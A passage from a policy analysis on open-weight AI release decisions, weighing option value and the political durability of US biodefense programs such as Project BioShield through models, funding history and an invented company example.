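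The usual example is a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The value of the crops is known, but the forest might contain something valuable that nobody has discovered. OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through such a case over two periods. Clearing the forest in the second period yields 140, while keeping it yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. An owner who waits can therefore take 320 in the first case and 140 in the second, but one who clears the forest at once can never choose to keep it.

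Publishing weights is similar. In the following illustration, all values are net benefits compared with keeping the model hosted. The public defense has a 60% chance of lasting, and the developer learns after two years whether it will.

| Choice | First two years | Later, if the defense lasts | Later, if it doesn't | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +10 | +50 | −60 | 16 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
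| Wait, then publish only if the defense lasts | 0 | +50 | 0 | 30 |

A developer that considered only the first two choices would publish, because 16 is better than nothing. Waiting is better still, even though it gives up the benefits of the first two years.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes option value as the difference between choosing after learning and choosing on expected values alone. Let B be the later benefit of either choice and E its expected value. Then

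option value = E[max(B if published, B if hosted)] − max(E[B if published], E[B if hosted]).

In the example, this is 30 − 6 = 24. It can't be negative, because someone who learns more can always make the same choice as before. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk, so a developer that cared only about the average outcome would still have a reason to wait.

The 24 units are the value of learning for a developer that has already decided to wait. Waiting forfeits 10 units of early benefits, so its net advantage over publishing immediately is 14 units, which is the figure a developer needs when deciding whether to delay. Economists have used similar names for these two measures, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how they relate.

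Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) write in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the original result on the irreversibility effect applies to all-or-nothing choices with uncertain future benefits and a chance to learn. Publishing a model's weights fits that description fairly well. Economists have disagreed about whether the effect extends to choices of degree, such as how much to invest, but Narain and colleagues argue that it is common in those choices too.

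Learning is the condition most likely to fail. Fisher points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if no information arrives in the meantime. If a government withdraws defenses at a constant and known rate, a developer that sees no withdrawals for two years learns nothing about the next ten. It would face the same risk after waiting and would have lost two years of benefits. Waiting makes more sense when a specific event will be informative, such as an election or the first budget of a new government. It also makes more sense when the withdrawal rate is uncertain, because a program's survival under a president who opposes it would be good evidence that it is durable.

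A developer can restrict a hosted model after a public defense is cut, without having to predict anything. But this works only while the model stays hosted, so a short delay before publishing the weights provides little of this protection.

Delay can also cause permanent losses. The OECD notes that money spent on reducing emissions may be unrecoverable, but the damage from waiting to address global warming may be permanent too. Patients could likewise die because a laboratory got a useful model two years late. Option value supports caution only after a developer has counted losses like these.

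No one knows how large the effect would be in a real release decision. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount respondents would pay. For AI releases, uncertainty about how much harm would occur without the defense is so large that it may matter more than option value or availability.

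### Commey's irreversibility term

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes a separate cost for weights that nobody can recall. The paper compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. For each policy r,

welfare = discounted sum of (benefits − harm) − I_r.

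The last term, I_r, is the expected loss from persistence that the yearly harm doesn't already include, and it is counted once. Commey sets it at 0.38 for open weights with safeguards, 0.52 for minimally restricted weights and zero for controlled access. These are illustrative values in arbitrary welfare units. Commey also tests positive values for controlled access, because it too can cause lasting losses, for example if an attacker compromises the provider.

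With the starting values, giving defenders early access for 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067, followed by safeguarded open weights (−1.112), controlled access (−1.459) and minimally restricted weights (−1.955). When Commey varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations, safeguarded open weights scored best in 43.6% of them and controlled access in 18.3%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. With wider ranges, they were 33.4% and 32.3%.

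The defenders in Commey's analysis are mostly groups that use the AI model to protect themselves, such as open-source software maintainers. He assumes that they never lose the capability once they have it. He also rules out common shocks, which are events that affect several ways of obtaining the model at once. These simplifications keep the mathematics manageable, but they leave out the kind of loss that happened in American biodefense in 2025. His recommended triggers for reviewing a release include failure to deploy promised mitigations but not withdrawal of existing ones.

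Political durability could enter his model through I_r. If the yearly harm assumes a permanent defense, the one-time cost can include the extra harm expected in years without it. With a discount rate of ρ and no end date, that extra harm is

L × c × d / [ρ(ρ + d + r)],

where r is the restoration rate and not the policy. For the main example and Commey's discount rate of 35% a year, this comes to about 24 units. Without discounting, the extra harm over the first ten years alone is about 124. A 35% rate counts harm in year ten at only 3% of its present value, which is hard to justify for deaths, so the choice of rate needs its own defense. The developer also has to avoid counting the same harm twice, by putting it either in the yearly figures or in the one-time cost.

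### Objections that change the number

Defenses may improve as well as disappear. Tse and colleagues expect open models to help defenders build better tools, and new surveillance methods could increase c over time. This is a fair objection to estimates that include only losses. Suppose a defense prevents 60% of harm at release and would improve steadily to 80% over ten years if maintained. With the same withdrawal and restoration rates, average residual harm falls from 52 units to about 45. That is within the developer's limit of 50 but above the 40 the developer expected on release day.

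A defense that is down on release day but may return also counts under the same method. With the rates above, it would be available for about 52% of the following decade, so if it prevents 60% of harm while available, it would reduce harm from 100 to 69. A developer that ignored it because of a recent cut would overestimate the harm. But the chance that the defense will return is also a reason to keep the model hosted for now, because the developer can publish the weights after it does.

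A crisis may restore funding faster than ordinary politics. Congress provided large sums after the anthrax letters, Ebola and COVID-19. Restoring the defense in one year instead of four would raise average availability to 0.92 and lower residual harm to 45. One-year restoration is a reasonable assumption if the crisis is an unrelated outbreak.

If a defense is restored only after an attack begins, it comes too late to prevent much of that attack's harm. This matters especially for biology, where Greenblatt attributed most of the expected deaths to a rare but very lethal pandemic. A vaccine program that restarts after such a pandemic begins can still save people later in the outbreak, but it deserves less credit than one that was ready on the first day. Restored funding may also fail to bring back suppliers that lost contracts in earlier cuts, because irreversible investment is especially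 sensitive to risk, as Pindyck noted in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990).

Newer models may soon replace the release. If the harm from an open model halves every year, most of it falls in the early years, when the defense is likely still working. Average availability, weighted by harm, is then about 0.90, and the 60% defense leaves 46% of the total harm instead of 52%. Total harm is also much lower, because few people still use the model after several years.

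A model doesn't become less capable because a better one exists. Someone who wants help with a weapon may keep using an old open model if the newer ones are hosted and refuse the request. A newer model reduces the old one's added harm mainly when it gives the same people at least as much dangerous help. The danger then remains, and the newer model's developer should count it. To justify a low figure for added harm, a developer therefore has to predict what people will be able to download, not just that AI will advance quickly.

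### Objections to the argument itself

If another developer would publish an equivalent model anyway, withholding this one may achieve little. Commey expresses the capability that publication adds for a group after t years as

q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to the group and λ is the rate at which it finds substitutes. With his starting value of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, publication adds about 39% of the model's full usefulness after one year and 6% after three. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route, gain nearly the full amount. Much of the concern about biological misuse involves people with limited training, so evidence that a foreign state has a similar model doesn't settle the question.

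The discount for political durability also depends on how soon an equivalent open model would appear anyway. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open models performed comparably to closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Commey. If an equivalent open model would appear in six months, this developer's release adds harm only during those six months. The defense's average availability over that period is about 0.98, so the discount is tiny.

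Discounting the defenses won't change the decision if people who would misuse the model can already download an equally dangerous one, because the new release then adds little harm. In Commey's analysis of an attacker who already has a substitute, publication is better if the yearly gains, including the harm that defenders prevent by using the model, exceed the added opportunistic misuse and the annualized one-time cost. This reasoning is weaker if the other release is only a prediction. Several developers could each publish because they expect the others to, and together create a risk that none of them would have accepted alone.

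Giving defenses credit in proportion to their availability still lets a developer count institutions that rarely fail. This answers another objection, which is that every safety judgment relies on institutions that could fail, such as hospitals, courts and electricity companies. On this view, a developer that refused to count them could never justify releasing anything. That would be a good objection to a rule that gave no credit to any defense that might disappear. Under proportional credit, an institution that fails once in 200 years and recovers within a year has an average availability above 99.5%, and relying on it in the main example would raise residual harm from 40 to only 40.3. The discount is large only for defenses that are easy to withdraw and slow to rebuild.

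The objection does show that developers should apply the same test to hosted models. Monitoring and refusals depend on a company that may change its policies, run short of money or suffer a theft. Commey acknowledges that his description of controlled access leaves out some of these dangers, including sudden withdrawal and political capture. If a provider might stop enforcing its safeguards, hosting should get less credit too. The gap between hosted and open models could then be smaller than the one calculated above.

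Finally, discounting these defenses could let a government's neglect block useful releases. A hospital in Kenya might lose access to an open medical model because Congress cut an American vaccine program, and the developer may feel that it is taking responsibility for someone else's failure. A hostile government could even discourage open models by cutting the defenses that make them safer.

These are real drawbacks, but they don't change the expected harm. A missing vaccine leaves people just as exposed to a disease whether or not the government is to blame. The objection is right, though, that a weakened defense shouldn't automatically rule out publication, because the decision also depends on the model's benefits. A model with large benefits may be worth publishing at 52 units of residual harm if it was clearly worth publishing at 40. Its benefits may also be greater after a cut, if local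 health workers can use it to do some of the work that a closed program did. Discounting the credit given to a defense mainly affects close decisions, where the developer can consider a hosted or more limited release before giving up on the model.

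## Making defenses, and the credit given to them, more reliable

Governments can make defenses harder to withdraw, and developers can rely less on the ones that aren't well protected. In 2003, Congress tried to protect biodefense purchases by approving ten years of funding in a single law, but later Congresses moved about 40% of the money to other uses.

### Project BioShield's ten-year fund

Project BioShield is the federal program that buys countermeasures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies had avoided developing these products because the government might be the only customer, and it might not buy. Congress therefore appropriated $5.593 billion in advance for fiscal years 2004 to 2013.

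*The Project BioShield Act*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service report, explains how this was meant to reassure manufacturers. HHS could sign a purchase contract up to eight years before expected delivery, a limit raised to ten years in 2013. The contract set a quantity and a price, so the company knew the minimum it would earn if its product worked. The company could also receive up to half of the contract's value before delivery for reaching agreed development milestones.

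These early payments could reduce a company's losses if its product failed, but the rest of the money depended on delivery. BioShield's first contract, in 2004, was to pay VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. HHS ended it two years later because VaxGen had missed a milestone, and the company kept about $2 million.

The table shows where the ten-year fund went.

| Use | Millions of dollars | Share of the fund |
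|---|---|---|
| BioShield purchases | About 3,300 | 59% |
| Advanced development at BARDA | 1,825 | 33% |
| Basic research at NIAID | 304 | 5% |
| Pandemic flu preparedness | 137 | 2% |
| Canceled outright | 25 | Less than 1% |

Most of the diverted money still paid for work on countermeasures, so the 40% figure overstates the country's loss. But manufacturers had less money to compete for, and a developer counting on BioShield to buy a particular drug would have overestimated the chance of a sale. HHS had also spent more slowly than Congress planned, at about $330 million a year instead of $560 million. The unspent balance probably made the fund an easy source of money for other programs. The Congressional Research Service warns that a longer advance appropriation may be more likely to lose money this way.

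The White House could also have held up the money. *Project BioShield Funding*, an archived federal web page, says that the money became available only with the President's approval, and that in October 2004 President Bush gave the director of OMB the power to approve it.

### Annual funding since 2014

When the ten-year fund expired, Congress began funding BioShield one year at a time, starting with $255 million for fiscal 2014. Annual funding had reached $825 million by 2025 (Alliance for Biosecurity, *FY2026 Appropriations Request*, 2025) and was $850 million in 2026 (ASPR, 2026). After inflation, that is about what Congress originally planned to provide each year, and much more than HHS spent annually from the ten-year fund.

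The ten-year fund changed BARDA's contracts more than it changed total funding. Daschle, Gregg and colleagues (2018) report in *Budgeting for Medical Countermeasures* that contracts under the fund paid for all the late-stage work needed for FDA approval, as well as for the doses. With annual funding, BARDA could usually commit to only part of that work, and the rest depended on later budgets. Their source was BARDA's acting deputy director, who knew the contracts well but had reason to want a larger and steadier fund.

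Long projects are possible with annual funding. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Defense Department and NASA use it for complex purchases that take many years. But those agencies have large contractors and many employees to defend their projects in Congress, which a small vaccine program lacks.

Daschle and colleagues, writing for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, wanted to bring back advance appropriations. Senate rules limited such funding to a short list of accounts, and waiving the limit took 60 votes. Among other options, they suggested exempting BioShield from the limit, as Congress had already done for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. But in July 2025, Congress canceled about $1.1 billion that it had approved in advance for that corporation. An exemption makes advance funding easier to approve, but it doesn't stop a later Congress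 from canceling it.

A 2018 House bill would have allowed advance appropriations of at least $710 million a year for BioShield, according to BPC Action, the Bipartisan Policy Center's lobbying arm. The law Congress passed in 2019 authorized $7.1 billion through 2028 but did not appropriate it, although Inside Government Contracts' *PAHPAI Reauthorizes Key Biodefense Initiatives and Provides Opportunities for Industry Partners* (2019) says the law "appropriates" the money. A biotechnology trade group still praised the multiyear authorization for its "predictability", according to BioPharma-Reporter's *US Senate authorises increased spending on pandemic flu products* (2019).

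Industry groups are still asking for predictable funding. For fiscal 2027, the Alliance for Biosecurity (2026) requested $1.4 billion for BARDA's advanced development, $1 billion for BioShield, $410 million for pandemic flu and $1.588 billion for the stockpile, about 37% more in total than these programs received in 2026. The alliance represents drug companies and their laboratory and academic partners, so its members would receive some of the money. It argues that companies need a dependable buyer for products with no other market. That is still a good argument, but it supports steadier funding better than it supports these particular amounts. The alliance also wants the government to publish its multiyear budget plans on time, which would cost very little.

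### Trust funds and long contracts

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund for disease surveillance. One of its main examples is the CDC's wastewater network, which covers about 42% of the US population and can detect a surge four to seven days before clinics do. Congress paid to build the network with emergency money during COVID-19 but never gave it a permanent budget.

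The trust fund would receive mandatory money, which doesn't need new approval in each year's budget. It would automatically release additional money when an outbreak passed a set threshold, so health departments wouldn't have to wait for an emergency bill. Agencies could sign five- to ten-year contracts with private surveillance companies, and states that met federal standards could get matching grants.

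The Prevention and Public Health Fund is a useful precedent for the proposed trust fund. Congress created it in 2010 with mandatory money that was supposed to reach $2 billion a year by 2015, then reduced the amounts to pay for other things. In 2026 the fund still supplied $1.4 billion to the CDC. Mandatory funding has therefore protected a large part of the money for 16 years, but Congress could cut or repeal either fund with an ordinary law.

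A long contract gives more protection if canceling it is expensive. Suppose a vaccine contract costs $100 million a year for five years, and a new administration wants to cancel it after two. That would save $300 million, or $240 million after a $60 million cancellation charge, which probably wouldn't stop an official who dislikes the project. A charge of $250 million might, but it would also make the government keep paying for a vaccine that had turned out badly. A better contract would waive the charge if the product missed agreed scientific targets, as VaxGen's did. Even then, an administration could pay the charge, or wait for the contract to end and not renew it.

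Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also propose a reserve of private laboratory and manufacturing capacity. They model it on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines agree to lend planes to the military in an emergency. Drug companies would make a similar commitment and keep their plants busy with ordinary customers between emergencies. Those customers would help keep staff and equipment in place through a year of low public funding, but the reserve would shrink if companies closed plants or left the agreement.

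### Laws, states and other countries

A law that requires a defense to exist does little if nobody enforces it. Congress required both the White House pandemic office and the yearly countermeasures plan, but the office was empty for much of 2025 and the plan was late. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend more specific requirements for surveillance, including what share of the population it must cover and how quickly it must detect an outbreak. Congress, journalists and AI developers could then see when an agency had fallen short. The agency would still need an appropriation, and a later Congress could lower the standard.

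State governments have their own legal authority over public health, so a President can't close their programs by order. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance, and a group of northeastern states announced a similar partnership. Fifteen Democratic governors created the Governors Public Health Alliance a month later. The alliances began largely with vaccine recommendations, because their members no longer trusted the CDC's, but they also aim to share data and plan for emergencies.

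They offer some protection against a federal cut, but they have nothing like BARDA's program for developing new vaccines. They also depend on governors who may lose elections, and on health departments that rely partly on federal grants. The February 2026 order to revoke $602 million from four states showed how a President can pressure them. Because membership follows party lines, an outbreak could also start in a state that belongs to none of them.

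When countries pool money for a program, no single government can end it. CEPI, for example, could pay for Moderna's H5 trial after HHS withdrew. But several donors may cut their contributions in the same recession, and countries with vaccine factories may keep the doses for their own people in a pandemic. A country can also lose access to shared defenses by leaving. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say that American withdrawal from international health partnerships is reducing the country's access to the data it would need to trace an attack.

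Shared institutions can also have disputes over control. Researchers in 198 countries share virus sequences through GISAID, a database that receives contributions from eight governments. It was the main source of coronavirus sequences during the pandemic, but scientists and funders have criticized its lack of transparency.

### Defenses that work unattended

Ventilation and air filters remove some viruses from a building's air, so they can help against an unfamiliar airborne pathogen before anyone knows there is an outbreak or has a test for it. Thousands of separate owners pay to run them, so one budget decision can't turn them all off. But owners have to replace filters and pay for electricity, and some may turn down the fans to save money. Ventilation also does little against diseases that spread by touch or through food.

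Stockpiles also outlast their funding, and a developer can look up when the doses expire. An FDA program can extend the expiry dates of some stored drugs after testing them, but it doesn't cover vaccines or antitoxins, which were among the most expensive products BioShield bought. About 90% of BioShield's purchases in its first ten years were for anthrax, smallpox and botulism, so even a well-kept stockpile may offer little against a new virus.

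For products that also have ordinary customers, such as antibiotics, the government can pay the manufacturer to store the stock. The manufacturer sells the older units and replaces them with new ones, so the supply never expires. This costs less, but it is less durable after a funding cut because the manufacturer can sell the stock once the contract ends, whereas drugs in a government warehouse stay there until they expire.

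FDA approvals also last without yearly funding. According to ASPR, BARDA-supported products had received 110 approvals, licenses and clearances by March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024. An approved product may be quicker to bring back than an experimental one if somebody can still make it. The military's adenovirus vaccine took ten years to replace because nobody was still able to make it.

### Credit for a bad budget year

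A developer can't make Congress fund a surveillance network, but it can decide how much to rely on one. Weighting a defense by its average availability accounts for withdrawals, but the average can be high even if protection is very poor in some years. A stricter rule is to give the defense only its minimum credit, which is the protection that would probably remain in a bad budget year.

The President's latest budget request, for fiscal 2027, is a convenient model of a bad year. It would give BARDA's three main budget lines 19% less than they received in 2026 and end the hospital preparedness grants. The minimum credit for work that depends on those grants would be close to zero, while ventilation would keep most of its credit. BARDA is harder to judge, because a 19% cut could end some projects and leave others untouched. If a developer relies on one vaccine project, the minimum credit for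 that project should include only what would survive cancellation, such as doses already in storage.

A budget request can overstate the cuts that will happen, since Congress rejected most of those proposed for 2026. It also doesn't show losses like that of the White House's biosecurity staff, so a developer has to look at staffing and contracts as well.

### Dated assumptions, staged access and reassessment

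A developer is more likely to notice a cut to a public defense if it lists each defense it relies on as an assumption, with the date someone last checked it. A named employee whose pay doesn't depend on the model's sales should check each assumption and be able to demand a new review of the release. Each entry should list warning signs that the employee can observe, such as an unused contract option or a site that stops reporting. If the terms of a program's contract are secret, as they were for the CVE catalogue, the developer should give that program only minimum credit.

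Staged access gives the developer time to check these assumptions. The developer can offer the model first to vetted users, then to the public on its own servers, and publish the weights only after an event that tests the defense, such as a contract renewal or a new government's first budget. The waiting period should end on a stated date or event, because an open-ended delay can become a refusal that nobody has to justify.

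If an owner reports that a defense has weakened, the developer's options depend heavily on how it released the model.

| Possible response | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Block more biology requests | Can take effect for every user within days | Affects only people who install a new version |
| Limit access to vetted users | The provider can close other accounts | Existing copies stay in use |
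| Look for misuse | The provider can search its own records | Only hosting companies that cooperate can do this |
| Withdraw the model | Possible | Only from official download pages |
| Help repair the defense | Possible | Possible |

Once a model's weights are published, a reassessment is probably most useful if it changes the decision about the next model. The developer can also warn health agencies and pay for some of the lost surveillance, but both take time and neither makes the published model less capable.

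### An invented release

Suppose a company called Larkfield has a model that speeds up vaccine research but could also help someone make a biological weapon. Larkfield expects that publishing the weights would cause 100 units of harm a year if there were no public defenses. It is willing to accept 50.

Larkfield relies on two defenses. A surveillance network prevents 30% of the harm by itself, because officials can isolate patients sooner. If the network is working, a vaccine program halves the remaining harm. Without the network, the doses arrive late and the program prevents only 20% of the harm. Larkfield records both assumptions in January.

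| Assumption | Owner | Warning signs | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network reports unusual illness within three days | Head of policy | Sites stop reporting; grants end; reports take a week | Monthly, and at the start of each fiscal year |
| The vaccine program keeps a trained production team | Head of biosecurity | Trials pause; senior staff leave; the government doesn't renew the contract | September, when the contract is due for renewal |

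Larkfield puts the chance of renewal in September at 80%. It then estimates for how much of the next ten years each combination of defenses would be working. It assumes that if the contract ends, the vaccine program won't return within those ten years.

| What is working | Harm per year | Share of time, estimated in January | Share if the contract is renewed | Share if it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
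| Both defenses | 35 | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| Surveillance only | 70 | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Vaccine program only | 80 | 8% | 10% | 0% |
| Neither | 100 | 12% | 10% | 20% |
| Average harm per year | | 53 | 48 | 76 |

To calculate minimum credit, Larkfield imagines a year in which the vaccine contract has ended and the network has lost so many sites that it prevents only 20% of the harm, leaving 80 units of harm. The three ways of counting credit lead to different decisions.

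| Credit | Expected harm per year | Decision in January |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 35 | Publish the weights now |
| Discounted | 53 | Host the model, and publish after September if the government renews the contract |
| Minimum | 80 | Keep the model hosted unless Larkfield can make it less dangerous |

Discounted credit gives Larkfield a good reason to wait, because it will learn something important in September. But even after a renewal, harm would be above 50 for a quarter of the next ten years. If Larkfield means 50 to be a limit for every year, not just an average, it should use minimum credit. Minimum credit is also the safer choice when most of the expected harm comes from a rare but very deadly pandemic, since several good years can't make up for one without the defenses.

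Larkfield still has a way to publish under minimum credit. If filtering virology out of the training data lowered the harm before defenses from 100 to 60, the harm remaining in a bad budget year would be 48. The company can make that change without relying on Congress.

### Costs of stricter rules

Waiting until September would delay the model's benefits by about eight months. Laboratories that can't send confidential data to an outside company might have to do without it until then, and some of the research they postpone could be on vaccines. Under minimum credit, they might never get the model. Larkfield should count these losses alongside the harm it avoids. It might reduce the losses by running the model for selected hospitals on secure servers, although this would take work and wouldn't suit everyone.

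The rules would also require AI companies to make judgments they aren't used to making. Larkfield's staff would have to follow appropriations, read contract notices and estimate what a new health secretary might do. Political scientists find such predictions hard too. A company that writes down a high chance of cuts under one party may also anger officials who regulate it or buy its products, so its staff may be tempted to understate that chance.

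If the surveillance network prevented 40% of the harm instead of 30%, Larkfield's discounted estimate would fall from 53 to 48, below its limit of 50, and Larkfield would publish in January. No one could measure the network's effect precisely enough to tell 30% from 40%. Larkfield should therefore set its limit before it makes the estimates, report a range, and say which assumptions would change the decision. An outside reviewer should check the assumptions, because a company that wants to publish can otherwise adjust its guesses until the total falls below the limit.
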